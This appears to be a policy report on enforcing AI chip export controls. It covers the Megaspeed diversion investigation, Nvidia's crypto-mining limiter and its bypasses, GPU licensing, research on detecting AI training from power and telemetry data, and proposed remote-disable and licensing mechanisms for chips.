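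Companies can also have many names, and registering another one costs far less than a single AI server. A rule the Commerce Department announced in November 2026 partly addresses this. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the rule's limit on computing capacity counts linked data centres together. But the rule applies when suppliers know that the capacity will exceed the limit, so its effect depends largely on whether they notice the links.

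### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, is the most closely examined test of these checks. A summary on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, cites Malaysian and Indonesian customs records showing that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 GPUs, by November 2025. More than half was from the Blackwell generation.

*Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, an October 2025 New York Times article copied by World Trade Scanner, quotes Nvidia's finding that Megaspeed was wholly owned by a company based outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. In a letter to the Commerce Department that month, Senator Tom Cotton relied on press reports to call Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government (Cotton, 2025). Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can change owners, but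 a list of shareholders doesn't show who will end up with the chips.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. These dates come from a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), which announced no charges against Megaspeed.

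On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang gave senators Nvidia's account of its checks on Megaspeed. Nvidia staff visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence of diversion, but some equipment was still in boxes. Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let them inspect some of those boxes, so Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, stopped shipments, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*. The Korea Times reported that Huang said customers often keep servers boxed for weeks or months before setting them up, so the boxes alone were not suspicious.

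The government had requested records only a month earlier, which may also have influenced the decision. Huang didn't know when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department that it was stopping sales. It is also unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for these checks. Lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it.

Nvidia continued to defend Megaspeed in public. In October 2025, four months after the no-sell decision, a spokesman told the Times that Nvidia employees had visited again that week, found no evidence of diversion and confirmed that Megaspeed was running a small commercial cloud. Nvidia could have found no evidence and still been worried enough to stop selling, but readers who didn't know about the decision would have been badly misled about how much Nvidia trusted Megaspeed.

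According to MEXC's summary, Nvidia's visitors saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs in the data centres. If more than half of the 136,000 GPUs were Blackwells, there were over 68,000 to account for. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but wouldn't say whether the quantities in storage matched the number still unaccounted for, even though the records were kept mainly to allow that comparison.

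Megaspeed also seems to have kept receiving Nvidia hardware after June 2025. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, said so in RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), and asked whether Nvidia's list covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. RedState is a partisan site, but The Straits Times also describes shipping records in which Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit. The imports may have been legal, but they suggest that some suppliers kept selling servers with Nvidia chips to Megaspeed after Nvidia decided to stop.

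On 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them US-controlled technology, and the department will probably refuse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Nvidia of selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies", according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

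The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* names all seven companies. Four of them (Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions, Speedmatrix and MSFusion) don't have "Megaspeed" in their names. A supplier that searched its orders only for that word would have missed them.

The government listed the companies because it saw a significant risk of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof of a crime. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says it complies with US export controls, and has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

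Huang's position became more cautious. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compared two of his written statements. On 1 December, Huang told House committees that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". Two days later, he told senators only that he "did not believe" it was diverting chips there, and that Nvidia was still investigating (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

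### What serial numbers show after a resale

Sellers can use their records to trace a device to its original buyer after the sale, as Gigabyte said it did with servers reportedly found in Shanghai. Bloomberg identified the servers from serial numbers in Chinese documents and published its report on 27 November 2026. Three days later, Gigabyte said it had matched the numbers to its Malaysian customer. Without its records, Gigabyte would have known only that somebody had one of its servers, which contained 72 Blackwell chips.

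The records didn't show how the equipment had reached Shanghai, and Gigabyte said it didn't know. The company didn't name the customer and declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. According to *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China*, Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted the hardware. A serial number can lead an investigator to the first buyer, but that buyer may have resold the server honestly.

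The discovery also depended on luck, because the serial numbers happened to appear in financial documents. A smuggler who kept them out of such documents would be harder to catch. Bloomberg found the numbers roughly a year after the sale, and Gigabyte believed it had sent the same customer more small shipments in the meantime.

A register could track later sales if every owner had to report them, as car owners do. Honest companies would probably comply, but a smuggler would not, and the register would continue to show the server in Malaysia until somebody visited. Sharing the records more widely could still help. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent unauthorised re-exports, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Nvidia will also require GPU-focused cloud companies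 outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, which should reduce its reliance on visits.

### Activation at first use

A vendor could go further and ship each card locked. When the card was first switched on, it would prove its identity using its built-in key, and the buyer would sign in. The vendor would check that this buyer had bought this card before unlocking it. This would tie the card to a registered buyer in a way that a printed label and a sales record can't.

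If Megaspeed's GPUs had required activation, Nvidia could have counted, without opening the boxes, how many had ever been switched on. Activation would also stop a sealed server from working if a thief took it from a warehouse.

Requiring activation would do much less to stop a dishonest buyer. A shell company registered as the buyer could activate the servers in Malaysia, switch them off and ship them to China. If activation required only a password, the company could ship the servers unopened and email the password to Shanghai. To prevent this, the vendor would have to check the servers' location at activation and keep checking it afterward.

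Gaming cards would have a similar problem. A reseller with an invitation could activate the card and sell it as opened. Nvidia could prevent this by making the card work only with the original buyer's account, but the buyer then couldn't give it away or sell it second-hand. It could allow transfers after, say, six months, when the shortage and the markup might be gone. That would hurt resellers, but also honest owners who needed to sell sooner.

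## How have vendors limited what a sold card may do?

Checks at the sale or at first use leave the buyer free to do anything with the card afterward. Nvidia has tried to limit later use in at least three ways. It slowed cryptocurrency mining on gaming cards, charges for licences to share a card between virtual machines, and forbids the use of its gaming drivers in data centres. None of these limits targets an individual card. Each is enforced at a different point, and some have worked much better than others.

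### Lite Hash Rate

During the card shortage, miners wanted GPUs mainly for Ethereum, then the most popular cryptocurrency to mine on them. Their cards calculated huge numbers of hashes, searching for one that met a target and earned the miner a reward. A miner's income therefore depended on the hash rate, the number of hashes a card could calculate per second.

In February 2021, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that drivers for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about 50%. Nvidia also introduced a separate line of mining cards without display outputs.

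Nvidia has never explained exactly how the limiter recognised mining, but Ethereum mining uses memory differently from games, which makes the two easier to tell apart. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, pointed out that the speed of Ethereum mining depends on how fast the card can read its memory, and that nearly all the reads are from random places. Games do a lot of arithmetic between reads and often need data stored close together, such as neighbouring parts of an image. Smith had not seen the RTX 3060's limiter slow anything except mining.

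The driver detected mining, but Nvidia didn't rely on the driver alone. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes Bryan Del Rizzo, a public relations director at Nvidia, describing a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware that would prevent anyone from removing the limiter. The card checked for Nvidia's signature on its software, so a miner couldn't simply edit the driver and load the altered copy.

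This design didn't require Nvidia to know who owned a card. Gamers and miners bought identical cards from the same shops, so Nvidia could hardly have listed the miners' cards in advance. It was easier to check for mining on every card of the model. The limiter worked entirely inside the PC and needed no telemetry, denylist or internet connection. But it also slowed mining by gamers, such as a student who mined overnight to help pay for the card.

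When Nvidia announced the RTX 3060 limiter, it said it was "not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold". In May 2021, it added the limiter to the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti, but only on newly made cards. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that these would carry a "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR) label on the box and in shop listings. Smith thought the label was probably legally required, since the new cards had a restriction that older ones with the same name lacked. The RTX 3090 had no limiter, because at $1,500 it took too long to pay for itself to interest most miners.

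### Nvidia's own mistake

Nvidia caused the limiter's first serious failure. In March 2021, less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, it gave developers and Windows testers a driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiter. Nvidia said it had accidentally included internal development code in the driver, which it then withdrew.

Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that by then it was too late. The cards accepted the driver because it had a genuine Nvidia signature. It had no expiry date, and many people had copies. The damage was limited because some of the other checks for mining still worked and there was no Linux version, which large mining operations would have preferred.

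Nvidia put the limiter back in driver 466.27, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. In May, it also began making RTX 3060 cards with revised firmware. The firmware on the new limited cards required a minimum driver version, which kept miners from going back to drivers without the limiter. Miners who already had an RTX 3060 could keep using 470.05.

### Seventy per cent, then all of it

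The revised limiter lasted longer, but a mining-software company gradually bypassed it. In August 2021, the company announced a workaround that recovered 70% of a card's full hash rate. TechPowerUp (2022) reported on 8 May that the company had reached 100% on every limited model except the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB version of the RTX 3080. Those two had a newer version of the limiter, and the company recovered about 90% of their performance within weeks, according to the hardware site Club386.

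Nvidia responded with driver 512.95, which reduced mining performance again. In *Nvidia's Latest Driver Update Tackles Cryptomining Crack*, Tom's Hardware expected serious miners to stay on the previous driver. Miners who also played games had more reason to update, so the new driver affected casual miners most, though they had probably contributed least to the shortage.

Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, and Nvidia's drivers stopped applying the limiter the next month. The release notes didn't mention the change, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). In a test for PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, an RTX 3080 Ti mining an older offshoot of Ethereum went from 75 million hashes a second to more than 103 million with the new driver. The old driver had therefore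 allowed about 73% of the new speed, well above the intended 50%, perhaps because the mining software included a partial workaround.

The limiter seems to have had somewhat more effect than "mostly meaningless" suggests. The revised cards went on sale in late May 2021, and nobody announced a full workaround until nearly a year later, about four months before Ethereum mining ended. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day in profit. At that rate, a card bought for $500 would pay for itself in 100 days. If profit fell in proportion to the hash rate, this would take 200 days with the limiter working fully and 143 days with the 70% workaround. Even a partly bypassed limiter made the cards a worse investment for miners, but there are no good figures on how many more cards reached gamers as a result.

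The limiter's main weakness was that it ran on machines the miners owned, and Nvidia had no server through which it could deny them access. One leaked or mistaken release was enough to help everyone with the same card.

### Paying to share a card

Nvidia's virtual GPU software is better placed to enforce a limit, because it withholds performance until the customer gets permission. The software lets several virtual machines, or simulated computers, share a physical card. One server can run many of them, for example to give each employee in an office a desktop with some graphics power. The customer pays for software licences in addition to the card.

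An administrator creates a small file called a client configuration token and copies it to each virtual machine. When the machine starts, its Nvidia software uses the token to find a licence server, run by either Nvidia or the customer. The machine takes a licence from the server's shared pool and returns it when it shuts down. A company with 200 employees but only 120 working at once can therefore manage with 120 licences.

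A machine without a licence starts at full speed, and the software then restricts it in two stages, according to Nvidia's *Client Licensing User Guide* for version 14. After 20 minutes, the software limits graphics to 15 frames a second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general calculations on a GPU. After 24 hours, the limit falls to 3 frames a second, CUDA stops working and some programs may not start.

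The newer edition for AI and other computing work limits performance in a single stage. After 20 minutes without a licence, Nvidia reduces computing performance to an idle level, and restores it fully as soon as the machine gets a licence. A machine that loses contact with the licence server after getting a licence keeps its full speed for seven days by default.

Seven days is longer than most outages last. The 20-minute limit is riskier because it seems to apply to any machine that can't get a licence when it starts. If a customer restarted 50 virtual machines while the server was down, all 50 might be nearly useless within half an hour, even though the customer had paid for every licence. Customers who run their own server can change the seven-day period, but then they have to keep the server working.

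The server tells its clients apart by MAC address, the number that identifies a network adapter. If a virtual machine loses power, it never returns its licence, and Nvidia warns that the licence stays assigned to the machine's MAC address for seven days. A virtual machine's network adapter is simulated too, so the licence is tied to a temporary machine that the customer's software created, and the physical graphics card can serve different machines the next day. This method is fine for counting how many people use the software but would be a poor way to restrict one physical card.

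Customers can cheat here too, but most are companies that have signed contracts, want technical support and expect to buy more. Miners had none of these reasons to cooperate. Some proposals for AI chips, known as offline licensing, would put a similar expiring permission inside the chip, where the owner's software could not easily interfere with it.

### Terms that only the contract enforces

Even this system relies heavily on trust. When several people share one server through the cheapest kind of licence, called vApps, each of them needs a licence, but the software checks for only one. With 50 people connected at once, only the contract requires the other 49. The version 14 guide has a similar rule for computing servers. A virtual machine with eight whole GPUs needs eight licences, but the software enforces only one.

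For some uses, the software checks nothing. Nvidia's guide marks these "EULA only", meaning that only the end-user licence agreement applies, and nvidia-smi shows the product as licensed even though it hasn't obtained a licence from any server. An auditor would have to compare the customer's purchase records with the number of people using the system.

Nvidia could presumably count every user, but it may have decided that a large company won't risk a lawsuit to save on licences, and that stricter checks would mostly cause trouble for paying customers.

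The data-centre rule relies even more heavily on contract. In late 2017, Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce drivers to ban their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. It explained that it had not designed gaming cards for long hours in tightly packed servers, and said it didn't intend to stop researchers from using them in small non-commercial projects. Nvidia also had a commercial motive, since its data-centre cards cost several times as much.

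The clause applies to the driver, because Nvidia no longer owns the card once it is sold. This makes little difference to most buyers, who need the driver to use the card properly. But the driver works the same way in a home and in a data centre. It could check for signs of a data centre, such as several cards in one machine with no monitor attached, though many hobbyists and university laboratories also have machines like that.

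Large cloud companies have good reason to obey the clause, because Nvidia knows who they are and they depend on it for more chips. Smaller hosts have less to lose. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) list the RTX 5090, a gaming card, among the cloud hardware they used. The driver ran on that card whether or not its host was breaking the clause. The card may have been in somebody's garage rather than a data centre, or the host may have had Nvidia's permission.

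Because the licence made an exception for blockchain processing, a company in 2021 could fill a data centre with RTX 3060 cards for mining without breaking the licence, even though the driver halved their speed. If the company used the same cards to train AI models, they would run at full speed, but it would be breaking the licence.

### Recognising the work from outside

To enforce a rule about AI training, a vendor would first have to detect training, as the limiter detected mining. Training is harder to detect because it resembles other legitimate work on the same chips, including inference (running a finished model to answer requests).

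To train a model, the GPUs first run it on some data, which researchers call the forward pass. In the backward pass, the GPUs work out how to change each of the model's internal numbers, or weights, to improve the result. They then update the weights. Inference, which means running the model without training it, needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes roughly three times as much computation as inference on the same text.

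Training also uses power in a regular cycle. When many GPUs train one model together, they all calculate, exchange results and start again, often about once a second. Their power use rises during the calculation and drops during the exchange. Inference is less regular because users can send requests at any time.

Rahman and Tajdari tried to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, taken once a second. These cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going in and out through the card's slot. None of them reveals the model or its training data. The researchers also compared the GPU's power readings with those from a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads on a desktop RTX 5080.

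The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop RTX 4050 to the B200, a data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, including 421 that they had disguised, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulations, video rendering and mining. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to separate training from everything else.

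The classifier used readings that cost nothing to collect and was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other workloads. It was also at least 99.4% accurate on each GPU model absent from its training data, so a vendor might not need a new classifier for each new chip.

### When the user disguises the work

A customer who knows about the monitoring will try to disguise training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari invented such disguises and then retrained the classifier to catch them, over five rounds. They tested 20 families of disguise in total.

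In the first round, the original classifier caught as little as 6% of some disguised training. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had already seen. Its performance on unseen disguises matters more, because a real evader wouldn't send the vendor samples. It detected an average of 95.2% of these when the evader had no inside knowledge of the classifier. In the last round, when the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, detection of unseen disguises fell to between 43% and 87%.

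Disguising a job spread over several GPUs was much harder, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of these jobs. This is encouraging, because nobody trains a leading AI model on one GPU. But the largest machines in the test had eight GPUs, while large training runs use many thousands, so an evader at that scale would have options the researchers couldn't try.

All these figures depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud company can be fairly confident of this when a customer rents its GPUs, because the company controls the server. An owner who controls the whole machine could falsify the readings, and no improvement to the classifier would help. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their method would need hardware that protects and signs the readings.

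Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by an H200 from outside the card, using a probe clamped around its power cables. They took 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, sampling ten million times a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Weight updates were especially recognisable because they briefly lower the power draw.

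The researchers then added 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had seen the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, depending on the model. An extra rule that checked for the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98%, but the researchers designed the rule after seeing the problem, and a new disguise might avoid it too.

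The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a job that normally takes 30 days would take about 42 to 98 days. Some evaders would accept that, but a company racing its competitors might not. But somebody has to install and guard the probe. All the recordings came from a single GPU, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on others.

A meter for the whole building would be easier to protect than thousands of probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that detects training from its rhythm in a data centre's total power use. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter caught at least 87% of disguised runs. In small experiments, the evader needed 93% to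 267% more computation to train a model equally well.

These results depend on how realistic the simulation is. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and they chose how strong to make the power swings caused by inference. Their method detects any strong, regular rhythm, so it would also flag other workloads that have one.

### Why 95% accuracy isn't enough

A classifier can be right nearly all the time and still be wrong about most of the GPUs it flags. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one that identified AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to hide it. Suppose a vendor monitors 100,000 GPUs, of which 100 are breaking a rule, and assume for simplicity that the classifier flags 95% of the rule-breakers and 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag 95 GPUs and wrongly flag 4,995.

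If 100 of 100,000 GPUs were breaking the rules, a test that caught 95 of them but also flagged 5% of the other 99,900 would wrongly flag 4,995 GPUs. The vendor would get 5,090 flags, and fewer than 2% of them would be correct. If the vendor restricted every flagged GPU, it would punish about 53 innocent owners for each guilty one (assuming one GPU each).

Even with the error rates of Rahman and Tajdari's better classifier, the vendor would catch about 99 rule-breakers and wrongly flag 3,057 other GPUs, so about 3% of the flags would be correct. That is far below the 97% in their own test because more than half of their runs were training, while only one GPU in a thousand is breaking the rules in this example.

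More frequent checks produce more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's main results use 30 seconds of readings per check, which allows 2,880 checks a day. At a 3.06% error rate, an innocent GPU checked that often would set off about 88 false alarms a day. The vendor would need a rule for combining the results, such as acting only when a GPU fails most of its checks.

Combining checks can help a great deal if their errors are unrelated. If the vendor in the 95% example acts only when a GPU fails three separate checks, it would flag about 86 rule-breakers and 12 or 13 innocent GPUs, so nearly nine in ten flags would be correct.

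The classifier's errors are probably related from one run to the next, as they would be for a GPU whose fingerprint had drifted. A scientific simulation that looks like training once will still look like training later. A second kind of evidence, such as a customer's records or a visit, would help more than running the same classifier again.

The vendor also has to know that the training broke a rule. A university and a smuggler's customer could train the same model on the same type of chip and produce nearly identical readings. Nvidia's mining limiter did not have this problem because it treated all Ethereum mining alike, and a mistake would only have slowed somebody's program. If a vendor used a classifier to decide which GPUs to switch off, a mistake could stop work at a hospital or laboratory, so the vendor would need much stronger evidence than a pattern in the power readings.

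## Could a vendor switch off one particular card?

Suppose investigators establish that an Nvidia GPU sold to a company in Malaysia is now running in Shanghai. Nvidia has the card's serial number on record and can recognise the key inside it, but might still be unable to stop the card from working.

A vendor could try roughly five things, listed here from mildest to strongest.

| Method | What must already be in place | Effect on an owner who stays offline |
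|---|---|---|
| Refuse updates and services | An identifier and a sign-in | Card keeps running on old software |
| Revoke the card's certificate | A key in the chip, and people who check it | Card keeps running |
| Driver or firmware refuses to run | An update containing the list of banned cards | Card keeps running unless the owner installs the update |
| Expiring licence | A licence check and a secure counter in the card | Card stops or slows when the licence runs out |
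| Physical disabling | Fuses that can ruin the chip, and something to trigger them | Depends on the trigger |

### Withholding services

Nvidia can easily refuse service, but a driver is a file that works on every card of the same model, so the owner in Shanghai can get a copy from anyone who has one. Nvidia could also refuse repairs, though somebody with a smuggled card presumably doesn't expect the warranty to be honoured. Losing access to cloud software matters more to owners who depend on it, such as a company that rents its virtual-GPU licences from Nvidia's server.

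### Revoking a certificate

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs prove their identity through attestation, using a chain of certificates that Nvidia can revoke. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes a service that reports whether a device's certificate is good, revoked or unknown. The sample response in the documentation is valid for 24 hours, so a verifier that checked daily would learn of a revocation within about a day. Nvidia's *Releases* dates the service to July 2023, when it covered the H100.

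Revoking a device's own certificate affects only that GPU, while revoking the certificate for its model, higher up the chain, would make every GPU of that model fail verification.

A GPU with a revoked certificate can still calculate. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement, but nothing forces them to. A bank that rents GPUs to process confidential records would probably follow this advice, because it wants proof that the hardware is sound. The owner in Shanghai, who has the card in their own rack, has no reason to run the attestation check.

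Some honest owners also keep their machines off the internet. For them, Nvidia offers a local attestation system that stores copies of the revocation data, according to its *Customer-Managed Attestation*. A site that rarely refreshed its copy could keep accepting a revoked GPU for some time.

### Firmware that refuses to run

Nvidia could put a list of banned cards in a driver, which would check the card's identifier and refuse to start if the card was on the list. The owner would then keep using the old driver, as miners did when Nvidia restored its mining limiter.

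Firmware gives the vendor more control. A card with secure boot starts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. Rollback protection adds a counter, which can only go up, that records the oldest version the card will accept. An owner who has installed the new firmware therefore can't return to the old one. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) concludes from Nvidia's product documents that the H100 has both features.

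Somebody still has to install the first update. Nvidia could load it at the factory, but a list written then can't include cards that are smuggled later, and later additions never reach a card that stays offline.

### A licence that runs out

Offline licensing avoids this problem, because the chip works fully only while it holds a valid, signed licence that expires after a set time. The chip doesn't need a constant connection, because the owner can load the licence from a memory stick.

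Petrie described how firmware could do this. The owner sends the chip's device ID to a regulator, by email if necessary. The regulator checks that this owner may use the chip, then signs a small file containing the device ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last just under six days at 2 billion cycles a second.

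When the chip starts, it looks for a licence and checks four things. The device ID on the licence must match the chip's, so the owner can't use one licence on more than one chip. The licence number must be higher than any the chip has already used, so the owner can't reuse a licence. The allowance must be a sensible number, and the signature must match the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.

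If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence's number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. To ban a single chip, the regulator stops issuing licences for its device ID.

The owner must not be able to change the device ID or the record of used licences. A chip with its own identity key could also sign its licence requests, which would stop someone from making them under a copied ID.

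The record is hard to protect because an owner could save the contents of ordinary memory and restore them later. Petrie suggested using spare fuses, which nobody can reset, but thought a chip might have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used up one fuse, 100 fuses would last 600 days with six-day licences, or more than eight years with monthly ones.

Longer licences delay a shutoff. If the regulator discovers a theft the day after issuing a monthly licence, the thief can use the chip for nearly another month. Owners might also save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposed that chips prove, through attestation, that they have used their old licences before they receive more.

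In this design, a chip loses the rest of its licence when it is powered off. A careful owner would therefore keep a spare licence, and so begin to build a stockpile.

### Slowing a chip down

An unlicensed chip could keep working at reduced capacity. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe licences that either shut the chip down or reduce its capacity when they expire. They point to Intel On Demand, through which Intel already sells licences that unlock functions in its chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a RAND proposal that would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its performance.

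In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) worked out how a chip might slow down AI work. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, and restricted different parts of its memory system while it ran the calculations that language models need.

Cutting the usable part of the GPU's large shared cache to an eighth reduced performance by 80% when a model was processing a prompt, because that stage reuses the same data. It made almost no difference when the model was generating its answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond cut generation speed by 80% but barely slowed prompt processing, so a vendor would need both restrictions to slow the whole job. In the simulation, performance settled within 80,000 clock cycles of a change, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

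Slowing a chip down might let a hospital finish urgent work while it sorted out a licence, but it also leaves a smuggler with some computing power. At 20% of normal speed, five chips do the work of one, which may be tolerable if the chips are cheap enough. At 1%, the same work takes a hundred chips, and the electricity alone would probably make them useless.

### Thousands of switches or one sealed box

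Firmware licensing depends on a few parts of the chip, such as the meter and the memory for used licences. Somebody with a good laboratory might defeat one of them. Petrie has since proposed two hardware designs that would make this harder.

In the first, the manufacturer scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each controls an essential operation, such as passing data in the right direction, and has its own allowance. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

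An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The chip would hold no secret key to steal, since each block needs only the authority's public key to check a signature.

A block generates a random nonce to request a licence, as in attestation. It accepts only a licence signed for that nonce, so it needs no permanent record of old licences. But the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a power cut, staff at a data centre with no internet connection would have to carry new requests out and new licences back in before any of the chips would run.

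In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting the protection around the chip instead, in a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the GPU, its memory and a second processor. The second processor monitors everything that goes in or out and can enforce rules. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the chip's secret keys. The manufacturer could also have the circuit blow many tiny fuses, permanently ruining the GPU.

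The tamper circuit is separate from the second processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The fuses therefore pose no risk to an owner who doesn't tamper with the box, even if it is online. But the second processor could also require a firmware update about every three months and block the GPU if none arrived, which would amount to an expiring licence.

A vendor could build a chip that blew its fuses on command, but this would be a bad idea because the owner would need a new chip if the command were sent by mistake. By contrast, a regulator that wrongly withholds a licence can correct the mistake with an email.

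### How soon could it be ready?

In April 2024, Petrie guessed that a firmware version would take three months to demonstrate and six to make robust, and that companies could deploy it within a year. The work looked easier than Nvidia's mining limiter because the firmware wouldn't have to recognise what the chip was doing. But the limiter's history also shows that if the vendor ever signs a flawed firmware release, owners who haven't yet updated past it can exploit the flaw indefinitely.

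More than two years later, Nvidia still says it has no such feature. The delay is probably due more to unwillingness than to engineering difficulty, since neither Nvidia nor its customers asked for the feature.

Building an off-switch into the hardware would take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes embedded off-switches as plausible but without a working prototype. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. A company that started at the beginning of 2027 would reach that point between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the sealed box is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security.

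None of these hardware designs would affect GPUs already sold.

### What a working chip is worth

A player whose $200 processor is banned from a game can still use it for everything else, or sell it. A disabled AI chip is worth only its parts, so its owner has a much stronger reason to pay for a way around the restriction.

The customs records on Megaspeed work out at about $34,000 of hardware per GPU, so assume that a working chip is worth $30,000. Let F be the one-off cost of discovering a bypass, u the cost of applying it to each chip, V the value of a working chip and N the number of chips. The bypass pays when

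F + Nu < NV

or, if u is less than V, when N > F/(V − u).

If finding a bypass costs $10 million and applying it takes $5,000 of work per chip, it pays off for anyone with more than 400 chips worth $30,000 each. TRT World reported that US prosecutors have charged smugglers over more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors, which would be about 5,300 chips at that price. For $200 gaming processors, a $10 million bypass would pay off only for someone with more than 50,000 of them, even if applying it cost nothing.

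Designers can do more by raising the per-chip cost u than by raising the fixed cost F. If every chip needs $28,000 of delicate laboratory work, the smuggler needs 5,000 chips to break even instead of 400. Above $30,000 a chip, the bypass loses money on every chip. The main advantage of using thousands of separate blocks is that they raise u, because an attacker who has learned how to defeat them still has to repeat the work on every chip.

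Petrie designed the blocks to resist a secret project with a budget of $1 billion. At $5,000 of work per chip, such a project would need more than 40,000 chips to justify the expense. Megaspeed alone imported 136,000. A government might spend the money anyway if it couldn't get the chips another way.

People evading a restriction will choose the cheapest way around it, as they do with game bans. If a Chinese company can rent the same computing power abroad for less than it costs to unlock a smuggled chip, it will rent. The restriction will then have stopped the smuggling, but the company will still be using such chips.

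### Stolen phones

Phones provide the best evidence on whether disabling a device deters people from taking it. A carrier can block a phone's IMEI, which stops the phone from making calls through that carrier's network but leaves it otherwise working. An activation lock works anywhere and prevents anyone from setting up the phone again without the owner's password.

British networks block stolen phones, but many foreign networks don't, so a phone blocked in Britain may still work abroad. BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs* reported that thieves stole 80,000 phones in London in 2024, up from 64,000 in 2023. The Metropolitan Police estimated that 78% of the stolen phones later connected to networks overseas. Tahir (2025) reported a police allegation that one smuggling network had sent up to 40,000 phones from Britain to China in a year.

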